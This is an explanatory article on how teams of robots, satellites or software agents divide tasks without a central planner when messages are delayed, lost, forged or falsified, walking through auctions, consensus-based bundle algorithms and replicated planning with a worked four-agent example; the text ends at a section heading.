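# Dividing tasks among AI agents when messages are lost or forged

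## The task allocation problem and the ways a message can fail

Task allocation means deciding which member of a team does which task to get the best total result for the team. The literature calls the members agents, whether they are robots, satellites or programs. *Multi-Agent Algorithms for Collective Behavior* (Rossi, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2021) lists uses of such teams, including patrols by uncrewed aircraft, satellite formations for astronomy and Earth observation, and planetary exploration by several robots. Software agents that split a large job face the same problem.

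A single planner with all the information could divide the tasks and send out orders. In *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, Lott and Honary (2026) compare six methods that work without a central planner. They give the usual objection to having one, which is that it concentrates communication, computation and decision authority at one node. If that node fails or drifts out of radio range, nobody has a plan. In a decentralised team, each agent decides for itself from what it observes and what the others have sent it, so the team depends heavily on messages. Two agents with different information can both claim a task, or each can leave it to the other.

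### Agents, tasks and scores

A team of n agents has a list of m tasks to divide. Agent i's score for task j, c(i, j), is the value it expects to produce by doing that task. The variable x(i, j) is 1 if agent i does task j and 0 otherwise. The problem is to choose the x values that maximize the sum of c(i, j) · x(i, j) over all agents and tasks, given that at most one agent does each task and no agent takes more tasks than it has room for.

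The running example has four agents, A to D, and four tasks, 1 to 4. Each agent can take only one task, and ties go to the agent with the earlier letter.

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 9 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

There are 24 ways to give every agent a different task. The best gives task 2 to A, task 1 to B, task 3 to C and task 4 to D, for a total of 9 + 9 + 6 + 5 = 29. The worst totals 10. The best assignment leaves out the highest number in the table, A's 10 for task 1, because if A takes that task the team can reach 28 at most (A on 1, B on 3, C on 2, D on 4). A cannot discover this from its own row. It also has to know that B is nearly as good at task 1 and poor at task 2, which it can learn only from a message.

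This is the simplest member of a family of problems. *Task Allocation using a Team of Robots* (2022), a survey, sets out Gerkey and Matarić's standard classification, which sorts problems by whether a robot can do one task at a time or several, whether a task needs one robot or several, and whether the team allocates tasks only for the present or over a stretch of time. When each robot does one task at a time, each task needs one robot, and the team allocates only for the present, the problem is the optimal assignment problem of combinatorial optimisation, as *Robotic Brain Storm Optimization* (2021) notes for a swarm searching for signal sources. A central computer can solve it exactly and quickly with the Hungarian method, an algorithm from the 1950s, so the difficulty in the example is that no agent starts with the whole table.

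The problem is harder when each agent takes several tasks in sequence, because the score of a task then depends on what the agent does before it. For example, a target adds little travel if the agent's previous target is nearby, but much more if the agent's route brings it from far away.

The best allocation also depends on the team's goal. The example uses the highest total score. When allocations are judged by travel, the equivalent goal is the least total distance, which Lott and Honary call MinSum. Their alternative, MinMax, minimizes the longest route of any single robot, which roughly means finishing the mission soonest. Suppose two robots stand at positions 0 and 20 in a corridor, with targets at 5 and 12. If the robot at 0 visits both targets, the total distance and the longest route are both 12. If each robot visits the target nearer to it, the total distance rises to 13 but the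 longest route falls to 8.

One method can do better than another on the longest route but worse on total travel. In Lott and Honary's trials with four robots, ten targets and perfect message delivery, DMCHBA, which solves one enlarged assignment problem, had a median longest route of 22.5 steps, against 40 for HIPC, in which each robot also plans for its neighbours. DMCHBA's median total travel was 70 steps, against 51.5 for HIPC.

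### What the agents send each other

Different methods use different subsets of six kinds of message.

- State reports give an agent's own position, fuel or current plan. Some methods need nothing else: the DMCHBA robots send no bids at all, and each one rebuilds the whole assignment from the state that the team shares.
- Bids state an agent's score for a task in order to win it. In *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026), a design for satellites, a bid holds the identity of the bidder, the identity of the task and the score.
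- Awards tell an agent that it has won. They occur in methods where one agent acts as auctioneer; Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, replaced the auctioneer with local exchanges that bring all agents to the same list of winning bids.
- Acknowledgements tell the auctioneer that the award arrived.
- Releases give up a task that an agent had claimed. The satellite design calls them drop bids.
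- Completion reports tell the others that a task is finished and that they can strike it from their lists.

Of these, the bid requires the most trust. *Consensus Based Task Allocation for Angles-Only Local Catalog Maintenance of Satellite Systems* (Perone and Hays, 2026) describes satellites that track nearby objects with sensors that measure direction but not distance. To score an object, a satellite takes each axis along which the object's position or velocity is uncertain, multiplies the variance by the sine of the angle between that axis and its line of sight, divides by the range, and adds up the results. The same object can therefore score high for one satellite and low for another that looks along the uncertain axis. An agent that receives such a score as a bid does not receive the inputs, so it cannot check the bid unless it knows enough about the sender to redo the calculation.

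### Who hears whom, and when

Engineers describe the network with a communication graph. In the notation of Rossi and colleagues, the agents are nodes, and an arrow runs from agent j to agent i at time step k if i receives information from j at that step. The arrows can change from step to step, and they have a direction, so B may hear A while A does not hear B. Lott and Honary model this by deciding separately for each receiver whether a broadcast arrives.

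The diameter of the graph is the number of hops between the two agents that are furthest apart. It matters because agents that cannot reach each other directly depend on relays. If A, B, C and D stand in a line and each hears only its immediate neighbours, the diameter is 3, and A's bid needs three rounds of exchange to reach D. Many allocation methods rely on max-consensus, in which agents repeatedly keep the largest value heard from neighbours until all hold the same maximum. This cannot finish before the largest value has crossed the network. *Monitoring Diameters of Causal Communication Graph with Spatio-Temporal Logic* (2026) monitors the diameter while the team operates, since the number of rounds that a bundle-bidding protocol needs depends on it.

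Losing links can slow agreement or make it impossible. If the four agents form a ring, with A next to both B and D, the diameter is 2. Losing the link between D and A raises it to 3. Losing the link between B and C as well splits the team into two halves that can't reconcile their plans in any number of rounds. A and B, knowing only their own scores, do best with A on task 2 and B on task 1. C and D do best with C on task 2 and D on task 4. Each plan is sensible for its half, but two agents do task 2 and none does task 3. If a duplicated task counts once, at the higher of the two scores, the total is 9 + 9 + 5 = 23.

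Timing is the other property of the network that a designer has to settle. In a synchronous system, the agents work in rounds with a known time limit, and in each round they all send, then receive, then recalculate. An agent that hears nothing from C by the end of the round knows that something has gone wrong with C or with the link. An asynchronous system has no such limit, so silence may mean a crash, a lost message or a slow one. Lott and Honary test their methods in both kinds of system. In one set of trials, the robots stand still and deliberate in synchronous rounds until the plan settles or they reach round 500. In the other, which resembles most real teams, the robots plan as they move, and each recalculates when it lacks a valid target, regardless of what the others are doing.

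### The failures, from mild to severe

The failures below are listed in order of how much they can mislead the receiving agent. Delay, loss, denial and crash take away true information, while forgery, false messages and equivocation replace it with false information. A Byzantine agent is a team member that may behave in any way, including lying and staying silent.

| Failure | What the receiver gets | Is a member Byzantine? |
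|---|---|---|
| Delay | A true message, too late to act on | No |
| Random loss | Nothing, by chance | No |
| Deliberate denial | Nothing, because an adversary jams or blocks the link | No |
| Crash | Nothing more from one member, on any link | Only in the mildest sense |
| Forgery or replay by an outsider | An invented, altered or old message under a member's name | No, but it can look that way |
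| False message | An untrue message that really does come from the member it names | Yes |
| Equivocation | A message that conflicts with what the same member told others | Yes |

An agent can respond to random message loss by sending again, but how well that works depends on whether losses come singly or in bursts. Lott and Honary simulate both. If a link drops a quarter of its messages independently, three sends in a row all fail about 1.6 per cent of the time. In their burst model, at the same average loss, a link that has just dropped a message drops the next one with probability 0.85, and three sends in a row all fail about 18 per cent of the time. Denial is worse than either kind of random loss, because a jammer can block the one bid that matters for as long as it likes while letting nearly everything else through. The average loss rate is therefore a poor measure of the damage.

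Moniz, Neves and colleagues, writing about wireless teams, restate Santoro and Widmayer's result that if n − 1 or more messages can be lost in every round, no deterministic procedure guarantees agreement among n agents, even with strong assumptions about timing. Four agents that all hear each other send twelve messages a round, so losing three each round, such as everything one agent sent, is enough to rule out a guarantee. Santoro and Widmayer (2007) describe these faults as transient and able to occur anywhere in the system, so there need be no broken agent to find and exclude. This is a worst-case result. A team may still reach agreement under ordinary random loss, but a designer cannot promise agreement by a fixed deadline against every pattern of loss.

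Unlike message loss, a crash is permanent, and the crashed agent's claims stay in the other agents' records. Suppose B wins task 1 and then crashes. The other three still list B as the winner, so they carry on with tasks 2, 3 and 4 for a total of 20. If they had detected the crash, they could have moved A to task 1 and C to task 2 for a total of 22.

An outsider who can transmit on the team's channel can forge messages. For example, it might bid 12 for task 1 in D's name. A and B then give up the task, D has no record of the bid, and task 1 goes undone. The outsider can also replay a genuine message by recording it and sending it again later, such as a claim on a task that the sender has since released. No member has misbehaved in either case. But if receivers cannot check who sent a message and when, they cannot tell a forgery from a false message sent by D, and they have to treat D as if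 it were Byzantine.

Suppose D itself bids 12 for task 1, where its true score is 2. The message is authentic, but its content is false. D wins, and the total drops from 29 to 21 even if the other three agents divide the remaining tasks as well as possible. A faulty sensor or a sign error in the scoring code can produce the same bid, and the term Byzantine covers broken agents as well as hostile ones. A Byzantine agent can also do harm without bidding. In the line A–B–C–D, A and D learn about each other only through B and C, and either of those can withhold the information.

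Equivocation is even more damaging, because each listener hears a plausible claim. D tells B that it is taking task 1, tells C that it is taking task 3, and then does task 4. If B and C leave those tasks to D and never compare what they heard, tasks 1 and 3 go undone and the total is 14. If D had made both claims to everyone, the other agents would have seen at once that it was breaking the rule of one task per agent.

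Since a Byzantine agent may do anything, including fall silent, a design that withstands Byzantine agents also withstands crashes. But tolerating more types of fault makes a design more complex and increases the resources it needs to run. *Atomic Broadcast* (Cristian, Aghili and colleagues, 1985) found this in a family of protocols for delivering the same messages to every working member, which ranged from a simple one that handles only omitted messages to a sophisticated one that handles any fault. Walter and Suri similarly argue that treating all faults as malicious is over-pessimistic, and that real systems suffer mixtures of faults of different severity and likelihood. A design can also withstand only up to some number f of Byzantine agents, which depends on n.

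### What the damage looks like

All of these failures show up in the allocation in four ways.

A task is duplicated when more than one agent does it. *Auctions for multi-robot task allocation in communication limited environments* (Otte, Kuhlman and Sofge, 2020) describes a case in which an auctioneer awards an item to a robot, the robot receives the award, and its acknowledgement is lost. Because the auctioneer hears nothing back, it visits the item itself. A lost completion report has the same effect later in a mission, because robots that never learn a target is finished keep it on their lists.

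An uncovered task is one that no agent does. When there are as many tasks as agents and each agent does one, every duplicated task leaves another uncovered, as in the split ring. With spare agents or longer routes, either failure can happen without the other. Which is worse depends on the work. A second photograph of the same field wastes some battery, while an unsearched sector may contain the missing person.

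A poor assignment covers every task exactly once but gives tasks to the wrong agents. D's false bid led to one, with a total of 21. This failure is the hardest for the team to notice, because every agent's records agree and every task gets done. Only someone who knew the true scores could see that the total was 8 points too low.

Finally, the allocation may never settle. Lott and Honary distinguish a viable allocation, in which every target appears exactly once across the robots' routes, from a stable one, which must also stay the same for three checks in a row and then ten more rounds. In one of their methods, PI, robots compare how much each target adds to their routes. Even when every message arrived, PI reached a viable allocation in 97 of 100 trials but a stable one in only 70. A robot that loses a target has to rescore the rest of its route, and the new scores can reopen assignments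 the team had already settled.

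## How auctions and bid consensus divide the work

When every message arrives, a team can avoid duplicated and uncovered tasks in two ways. One machine can hand out the tasks, as in an auction with a single auctioneer. Or the agents can claim tasks for themselves and compare their claims until no two conflict, as in bid-consensus algorithms, which grew out of such auctions.

### One auctioneer

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) set out the pattern that most later task auctions follow. An agent with a task to assign becomes its manager and announces it. Agents able to do the task send bids, and the manager sends an award to one bidder, which becomes the contractor. Any agent can play either role, and often plays both at once for different tasks. A contractor can also split its task and announce the parts, becoming the manager of those parts.

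An announcement has four parts: a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid must contain, and a deadline. Smith's example is a network of sensor stations that maps vehicle traffic. A station with computing power but no sensors announces that it needs signal data from its own area. Each sensor station ranks the announcements it has heard by distance and bids to the nearest manager just before that manager's deadline. One station offers three sensors, and the manager awards it a contract for two of them. The bid describes the bidder, and the manager uses that description to judge how well the bidder suits the task. In most later auctions, the agent calculates its own score and sends only the number, so the message is shorter but harder for the manager to check.

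Smith assumed that every node could reach every other and that a lower-level protocol delivered messages reliably. When designers cannot assume this, they have the winning bidder acknowledge the award.

Suppose a base station auctions the four tasks of the running example one at a time, and every agent without a task bids its score. The total depends on the order. In the order 1, 2, 3, 4, A wins task 1, C wins task 2, B wins task 3 and D is left with task 4, for a total of 28. If task 2 comes first and task 1 second, A takes task 2, B takes task 1, and the team reaches the optimum of 29. If task 3 comes first and task 2 second, B takes task 3 and A takes task 2. C then takes task 1 for a score of 3, and the total is 23. Of the 24 possible orders, 4 lead to 29, 12 to 28 and 8 to 23.

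The station can remove the dependence on order by taking bids on all open tasks in each round and awarding only the task with the highest bid. *Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments* (Johnson, 2012) calls this the sequential greedy algorithm. In the example, it awards task 1 to A at 10, task 2 to C at 7, task 3 to B at 6 and task 4 to D at 5, for a total of 28 in four rounds.

A parallel auction is quicker. The station announces all the tasks together, collects all the bids and awards each task to its highest bidder. A then wins tasks 1 and 2 and C wins nothing, so this rule fails when each agent has room for only one task. Even when A has room for two, its bid of 9 for task 2 is unreliable, because it assumed that A would go straight there. The station can instead run the Hungarian method on all sixteen scores and get a total of 29. The parallel auction takes 13 messages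 (one announcement, four bids with four scores each, four awards and four acknowledgements), while auctioning the tasks one at a time takes 22 because the agents send ten separate bids.

Awards from a single auctioneer cannot conflict, because one machine writes them all. If agents act only on awards, no two agents do the same task, and every task that attracts a bid gets an owner. The quality of the result depends on the rule for choosing winners, which is why the totals of 23, 28 and 29 differ.

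An auction stops if the auctioneer fails, but the failure of a bidder is easier to handle. *Market-Based Multirobot Coordination* (Dias, Zlot and colleagues, 2005), a survey of market methods, describes robots that listen for regular "heartbeat" messages from their teammates and auction a failed robot's tasks again. When the auctioneer fails, though, the bids and the list of awards are lost. Contract Net limits the damage by spreading the manager's role, so that the team loses track only of the tasks that the failed manager had placed.

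Johnson thinks people make too much of this objection, because a designer can set up two or three backup sites that can run the same central planner. This is a fair answer to hardware failure, but a backup still needs the same bids and awards as the site it replaces, and those have to arrive as messages. Johnson instead objects to central planning because raw data may have to travel a long way to the planner, and because a slow or unreliable link delays every decision. If neither problem applies, Johnson recommends a central planner. Dias and colleagues likewise warn that where central planning is feasible, a market can be more complex to build and give worse results.

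### CBAA: one task per agent

Choi and colleagues' consensus-based auction algorithm (CBAA) replaces the auctioneer with a winning-bid table kept by each agent. The table records the highest bid the agent knows of for every task and who made it. Every bid starts at 0. The agents then repeat a round of four steps.

1. An agent that holds no task compares its own score for each task with the bid in its table. A task is valid for that agent only if its score is higher than the recorded bid.
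2. The agent claims the valid task for which its own score is highest, and enters that score in its table as a bid.
3. The agent sends its table to its neighbours and receives theirs. For each task it keeps the largest bid among them, which is a step of max-consensus.
4. If the largest bid for the task it claimed belongs to another agent, it drops the task and looks for a new one in the next round.

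With all four agents in range of each other, the running example takes two rounds.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims in round 1 | A 10, B 9 | C 7 | none | D 5 |
| Every table after round 1 | A 10 | C 7 | none | D 5 |
| Claims in round 2 | none | none | B 6 | none |
| Every table after round 2 | A 10 | C 7 | B 6 | D 5 |

In round 1, A and B both claim task 1. A has the higher bid, so B drops the task. In round 2, B's score of 9 for task 1 does not beat 10, its 4 for task 2 does not beat 7, and its 1 for task 4 does not beat 5. Only task 3 is valid, so B takes it. The total is 28, one short of the optimum.

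To gain the last point, A would have to move to task 2, C to task 3 and B to task 1. A and C would each lose a point and B would gain three. But A has its best task and has stopped looking for another, and the procedure has no way to make it give up a point so that B can gain more.

The same claims also lead to agreement when the agents are arranged in the line A–B–C–D and each hears only its immediate neighbours. B learns of A's bid of 10 for task 1 in the first round and claims task 3 in the second. D learns of A's bid through C in the third round, and from then on all four tables match. The delay does no harm here because D is not bidding for task 1. If task 1 had been D's best task, D would have continued to treat itself as the winner until A's bid reached it.

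In CBAA, agents share only the bids, so A and B could disagree about the wind, the map or the position of task 1 and still agree on its winner. In replicated planning, every agent runs the same planner on its own copy of the team's data, so differences between the copies can lead to conflicting assignments.

### CBBA: several tasks per agent

The consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA) lets an agent claim up to L tasks, so an agent's score for a task now depends on what else it has agreed to do. Each agent builds one bundle, a task at a time, and bids on each task separately. With 35 tasks and a limit of five per agent, an agent evaluates at most 165 candidates to fill its bundle. If agents bid on whole combinations, each would have 384,167 to consider.

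The bid for a task is its marginal score, the amount the task adds to the score of what the agent has already claimed. In Johnson's description, the agent tries each task not already in its bundle at every position in its planned path, without changing the times of the tasks already there, and keeps the position with the highest score. It then discards tasks whose marginal score does not beat the bid in its table and appends the best of the rest to the bundle. It repeats this until the bundle is full or no valid task remains. Keeping the old times fixed sometimes lowers the score, but otherwise an agent could indefinitely postpone a promised task to make room for a better one, and other agents may be counting on the promise.

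The bundle lists an agent's tasks in the order in which the agent claimed them, and the path lists the same tasks in the order in which it will do them. The order of claiming matters because the agent calculated each bid on the assumption that it had already won every task earlier in the bundle.

An agent that loses one task must also release every task it claimed after that one. Suppose A may take two tasks, and claims task 1 at 10 and then task 2 at 6. Task 2 would be worth 9 to A on its own, but A would reach it late after doing task 1. Now suppose B bids 12 for task 1, so A loses it. A can then go straight to task 2 and score 9, so its bid of 6 is out of date. If A left that bid in place, C could claim task 2 with a bid of 7. A therefore releases both tasks and starts again by bidding 9 for task 2. The drawback of this rule is that losing a single task can reopen several others, including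 tasks that nobody had contested.

### Keeping the tables straight when bids can fall

Max-consensus works in CBAA because the winning bid for a task never falls. In CBBA an agent can withdraw a bid, as A just did, so the highest bid anyone has heard may belong to an agent that has dropped the task. Agents that kept only the maximum would treat that task as permanently taken.

CBBA therefore has each agent send three lists. The list y contains the winning bid for each task, z contains the winner's name, and s contains the time of the latest news about each agent, whether received directly or through others. With four agents and four tasks, each message has twelve entries. For each task, the receiver compares the sender's lists with its own, then updates (copies the sender's winner and bid), resets (clears the entry so that the task is open again), or leaves its own entry unchanged.

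Johnson's thesis lists the rules in a table. In the version below, B is the sender, A is the receiver, and "newer news of C" means that B's timestamp for C is later than A's.

| B lists as winner | A lists itself | A lists B | A lists C | A lists nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Update if B's bid is higher | Update | Update if B has newer news of C or B's bid is higher | Update |
| A | Leave | Reset | Reset if B has newer news of C | Leave |
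| C | Update if B has newer news of C and C's bid is higher | Update if B has newer news of C, otherwise reset | Update if B has newer news of C | Update if B has newer news of C |
| Nobody | Leave | Update | Update if B has newer news of C | Leave |

A keeps its entry in every case the table leaves open. In the one remaining combination, B lists C and A lists D. A updates its entry if B has newer information about both C and D, or if B has newer information about C and C's bid is higher. A resets its entry if B has newer information about D but older information about C. Otherwise, A keeps its entry.

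Most of the rules follow from the principle that an agent is the best authority on its own claims. If B no longer lists itself as the winner of a task, A has no reason to keep listing B. The reset in the second row covers the case in which A believes that B has the task and B believes that A has it. Neither would do the task, so A clears the entry and the task is open to bids again.

When an update or a reset changes the entry for a task in A's own bundle, A releases that task and every task it claimed after that one, then starts building its bundle again. The team has finished when the tables stop changing.

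### How long it takes, and how good the result is

Choi and colleagues proved that these algorithms end in a conflict-free allocation and that this allocation cannot be arbitrarily bad. Four years earlier, Dias and colleagues had listed the lack of performance guarantees among the biggest drawbacks of market methods.

With n agents, m tasks, at most L tasks per agent and a network of diameter d, CBBA settles within min(m, n·L) · d rounds. Johnson's thesis prints the larger of m and n·L instead of the smaller, which gives a looser but still valid bound. In the running example, the bound is 4 rounds when every agent hears every other, and CBAA needed 2. In the line, the bound is 12 rounds, and CBAA needed 3.

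The proof depends on diminishing marginal gain, the condition that an agent's score for a task never rises as its bundle grows. The agent that can make the highest bid across all tasks makes it at once, and nobody can beat that bid later because scores never rise. The bid reaches every table within d rounds and never changes again. The highest bid among the remaining agents and tasks then can't be beaten for the same reason, and it reaches every table within d more rounds. At least one award therefore becomes permanent every d rounds, and there are at most min(m, n·L) awards to make.

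This argument also shows that CBBA reaches the same allocation as the sequential greedy auction. That auction needs fleet-wide agreement for every award, but CBBA can settle many awards at once, so it usually finishes well before the limit.

The second result is that the total score is at least half of the optimum. This is easy to show when each agent takes one task. Each greedy award blocks at most two pairings from the best allocation, one because it uses up the agent and one because it uses up the task. Both pairings were still available when the award was made, so neither can score higher than the award, and together they score at most twice as much. In the example, giving task 1 to A at 10 blocks A on task 2 and B on task 1, which score 9 each.

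The total can be close to half the best possible. Suppose agent A scores 10 for task 1 and 9 for task 2, while agent B scores 9 for task 1 and 0 for task 2. A takes task 1 and B is left with task 2, for a total of 10. Swapping the tasks would give 18. As the two 9s approach 10, the ratio between these totals approaches one half.

For bundles, the argument is simplest when no agent's bundle fills up. Each task in the best allocation belongs to some agent. That agent could have bid on the task when the greedy auction awarded it, and its score was no higher than the winning bid. Its score for the task cannot have risen since, so adding the task to its final bundle would gain at most the winning bid. Adding all of the best allocation's tasks this way would gain at most the sum of the winning bids, which is the greedy total. The best allocation is therefore worth at most twice the greedy total.

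These guarantees require the network to stay connected so that bids can reach the other agents. They also require honest bids, because the proof treats each bid as the agent's true score. Extra tasks must not reduce an agent's total value, and a task's score must not rise as the agent's bundle grows. A designer can easily violate this last condition without noticing.

The condition holds when a target is worth less the later a robot arrives and a detour never makes the robot arrive earlier, because adding a stop can then only lower the score of the other targets. Johnson shows that it also holds when each task has a time window. But the score that Johnson describes as the usual choice in practice also subtracts fuel for the distance that a task adds to the path, and this can break the condition. Suppose a robot starts at position 0 in a corridor, with targets at 5 and 12 that are worth 20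 points each, and loses one point per unit of distance. The target at 12 scores 8 on its own. Once the robot has decided to stop at 5, the target at 12 adds only 7 units of travel, so its score rises to 13.

A team may never settle if a task's score can rise once an agent holds another task. Suppose tasks 1 and 2 lie close together, and agents A and B can each take both. On its own, task 1 is worth 6 to A and 5 to B, and task 2 is worth 5 to A and 6 to B. Either task is worth 10 to an agent that already holds the other. A claims task 1 at 6 and then task 2 at 10, while B claims task 2 at 6 and then task 1 at 10. Each has been outbid on its first task, so each releases both. In the next round, A claims task 2 alone and B claims task 1 alone. Each then sees that the other's task would add 10 and outbids the other again. Both release everything, and the cycle repeats without end.

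One remedy is to stop an agent from bidding more for a task than it bid for the previous task in its bundle. In this example, all four bids are then 6, the ties go to A, and A does both tasks for a total score of 16, the best possible. The cap makes the bids obey the condition even though the true scores do not, so the team settles on an assignment. However, the 50 per cent guarantee no longer applies to the true scores.

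In practice CBBA does much better than half the optimum. According to Johnson, Ponda and colleagues (2011), in *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments*, it came within 93 per cent of the optimum in earlier tests, and the 28 out of 29 in the running example is a little over 96 per cent. Rodriguez, Tarawneh and colleagues (2026), in *Auction-Consensus Algorithm with Learned Bidding Scheme for Multi-Robot Systems*, argue that CBBA's hand-made greedy scores often lead to poor allocations, and they replace the bidding rule with a learned one. Both assessments can be right, since a greedy rule can do well on average but badly when an early claim gets in the way of later ones. All of these percentages also measure the result against the designer's scores, and Johnson points out that if those scores are approximate, even a perfect solution for them is approximate.

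### ACBBA: working without a common clock

CBBA assumes that neighbours exchange their lists in step. Johnson describes three unsatisfactory attempts to arrange this among real agents. A shared heartbeat left fast agents idle when it was too slow, and when it was too fast it shut out agents that had not finished calculating, which had the same effect as network links coming and going. Having each agent wait until it had heard from all the others solved that problem, but then a single agent out of range could hold up the team forever.

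The asynchronous version, ACBBA, lets each agent work on its own schedule. One part of the program continuously receives messages and resolves conflicts. Another rebuilds the bundle at intervals, but only if something relevant has arrived. The agent sends the results to its neighbours after each rebuild, so it never sends a claim that its latest calculation has already overturned.

Messages can now arrive late or out of order, so a record of the latest news about each agent is no longer enough to sort them. ACBBA attaches a time to every winning bid, so A can tell whether "C claims task 2 at 7" came before or after "C releases task 2". Some of its rules also compare the times of bids by different agents, so the agents' clocks have to agree at least roughly.

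The receiver also decides whether to pass the message on. It does not forward old or repeated information, which keeps traffic down. It sends its neighbours any information that changes its table, and if two accounts conflict and it cannot tell which is right, it sends its own version so that others can correct it. If an agent receives a lower rival bid for a task it is winning, it resends its own bid with a new time to confirm that its claim still stands. If bids are equal, the agent with the lower identification number wins the task.

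Johnson and colleagues ran ACBBA in real time with 8 agents, 35 tasks and at most five tasks per agent. The agents sent most of their messages in the first tenth of a second and stopped after 956, counting each broadcast once regardless of how many agents received it. An observer of the whole network can tell that the team has agreed when the messages stop. An individual agent cannot see this, and if new tasks keep appearing, the messages may never stop.

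Each agent therefore has to decide when to start work. It can start before the whole team has finished, as long as it has some confidence that the first task on its own path will not change. Johnson uses a parameter called separation time to estimate when this is true, and reports that it works reasonably well but that more robust methods are still needed. An agent that starts too early may travel towards a task it is about to lose, while waiting after its plan is final wastes time.

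## Deciding whether agents can be assumed to have the same inputs

Bid consensus takes several rounds because agents discover conflicts only after making their claims. If every agent already had the whole table of scores, each could work out the team's assignment alone, without anyone claiming tasks. This is called replicated planning, or implicit coordination. Robohub, a robotics news site, describes the usual arrangement, in which robots broadcast their observations and all run the same algorithm, "presumably on the basis of the same information". Each robot then does its own part of the resulting plan.

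In the running example, each agent broadcasts its row of four scores and then runs the Hungarian method on all sixteen scores. Every agent finds the same plan (A on task 2, B on 1, C on 3, D on 4), and the team scores 29 after four broadcasts. CBAA needed two rounds of claims and scored 28. Replicated planning also has no auctioneer to lose, but it works only if the agents' plans are identical.

### What has to match

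Agents must plan with the same scores, list of tasks, list of team members and settings. Each agent must also plan with the data it has published about itself, even if it has newer data. Suppose B's battery has drained, so its true score for task 1 has dropped from 9 to 7, and B has not yet told anyone. If B plans with the new score, its plan puts A on task 1 and B on task 3. A and C still plan with the old score, so their plans put A on task 2, B on task 1 and C on task 3. B and C then both do task 3, nobody does task 1, and the total score is 20. If B had used the old score, the total would have been 27.

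The agents must also run the same version of the same algorithm. A planner that makes random choices needs the same random seed on every agent. A planner that searches until its time runs out is unsafe even with the same seed, because an agent with a faster processor searches further and may return a better but different plan. A language model that gives different answers to the same prompt does not meet this condition.

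Agents need a fixed rule for breaking ties between plans. If B's score for task 1 were 8, the plan above would total 28, and so would assigning A to task 1, B to task 3 and C to task 2. An agent that keeps the first best plan it finds could choose either, depending on the order it lists the tasks in. If A and B choose different plans, both can end up on task 1. A rule based on the data, such as preferring the plan that gives A the lowest-numbered task, prevents this.

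Agents that add the same scores in the order the messages arrive can get different totals, which can accidentally break a tie. Computers usually store fractions with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the last digit. In standard double precision, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 and then 0.1 gives 0.6. Whole-number scores avoid the problem.

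Finally, the agents have to use data from the same moment and switch to a new plan at the same time. If A moves from task 1 to task 2 while C is still following an old plan that assigns it task 2, both will do task 2 until C switches.

### How one stale entry breaks the plan

Now suppose B's score for task 1 rises from 7 to 9. B broadcasts the update, C and D receive it, and A does not. A's table is correct except for that one entry.

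| | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's plan, with B at 7 | Task 1 | Task 3 | Task 2 | Task 4 | 28 expected |
| Plan of B, C and D, with B at 9 | Task 2 | Task 1 | Task 3 | Task 4 | 29 expected |
| What each agent does | Task 1 | Task 1 | Task 3 | Task 4 | 21 achieved |

A and B both do task 1, which counts only once, at A's score of 10, and no agent does task 2. No agent made a planning mistake, and each expects a good result.

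A small error can do more harm than a large one. A's planner switches to a different plan when its figure for B falls below 8, so an entry of 7.9 does as much harm as an entry of 0, and an entry of 8.1 does none. If A had a score of 0 for D on task 2, where the true score is 3, its plan would not change. A designer therefore can't make replicated planning safe by requiring the copies to be accurate to within, say, 5 per cent, because near a switching point a smaller difference can still change the plan.

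The same stale entry does no harm in CBAA, because A never uses its estimate of B's score. A bids its own score of 10 for task 1 and B bids its own score of 9, so B loses and takes task 3, for the usual total of 28. An agent that is wrong about its own score can still win a task it does badly, but the bidding gives that task only one winner.

Simulations can hide a planner's dependence on common inputs. Lott and Honary's planners kept working under message loss, but in a benchmark that gave them common inputs, which a real network may not provide.

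### Agreeing on the data before planning

The obvious remedy for differing inputs is to have the agents synchronise their data before planning. *Decentralized Task Assignment for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Alighanbari and How, 2005) examines this for fleets in which each aircraft runs a copy of the central planner, and gives examples where agreement on the data was necessary and could take a long time.

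How long agents take to get the same inputs depends partly on the kind of data. B is the authority on its own fuel, so the others need only B's latest report. But all four agents may measure the wind, and then they need to combine their readings into one figure. Suppose the readings of A, B, C and D put B's score for task 1 at 6.5, 8, 9 and 9, and the team's rule is to use the average, 8.125. If the agents stand in the line A–B–C–D and pass on every raw reading, each has all four after three rounds and calculates exactly the same average.

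To shorten messages, each agent can instead send only its current estimate and move it towards its neighbours' estimates. If each agent moves a third of the way towards each neighbour in every round, the estimates after three rounds are 7.46, 7.87, 8.41 and 8.76. A and B are below the switching point of 8, while C and D are above it, so A would go to task 1, B and C to task 3, and D to task 4, leaving task 2 uncovered. The estimates are not all above 8 until round 11. Averaging suits quantities that only need to be close, such as a formation's heading, but it works poorly when the agents' planners need identical inputs.

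Pujol-Gonzalez, Cerquides and colleagues (2018), in *Decentralized dynamic task allocation for UAVs with limited communication range*, summarise the case for and against consensus on data. Once the agents agree on the data, a deterministic planner guarantees consistent plans, and the agreement procedures can converge even while the network's links change. However, the procedures can take any length of time, and they cannot converge while the network is split. Consensus still works well in one example they cite, where aircraft tracking the edge of a fire agree on which section each will watch and, when conditions change, keep to their old sections until they have agreed on new ones. A fire's edge moves slowly, so the old division remains reasonable, but a team chasing vehicles could not rely on its old division in this way.

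Alighanbari and How's own solution accepts that the first synchronisation will be imperfect. Each agent makes a plan, and then the agents share planning data and plan a second time. In the running example, the second exchange could consist of each agent's two best options, scored by that agent:

- A sends 10 for task 1 and 9 for task 2.
- B sends 9 for task 1 and 6 for task 3.
- C sends 7 for task 2 and 6 for task 3.
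- D sends 5 for task 4 and 4 for task 3.

The agents plan again using only these eight numbers. B's own figure of 9 replaces A's stale 7, and all four find the plan worth 29. The original conflict remains only if A misses both of B's messages. If the link drops a quarter of its messages independently, the extra step lowers the risk of that conflict from 25 per cent to about 6. In Alighanbari and How's simulations, the step reduced conflicts and improved performance compared with plain replicated planning.

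### Letting the data differ and agreeing on the bids

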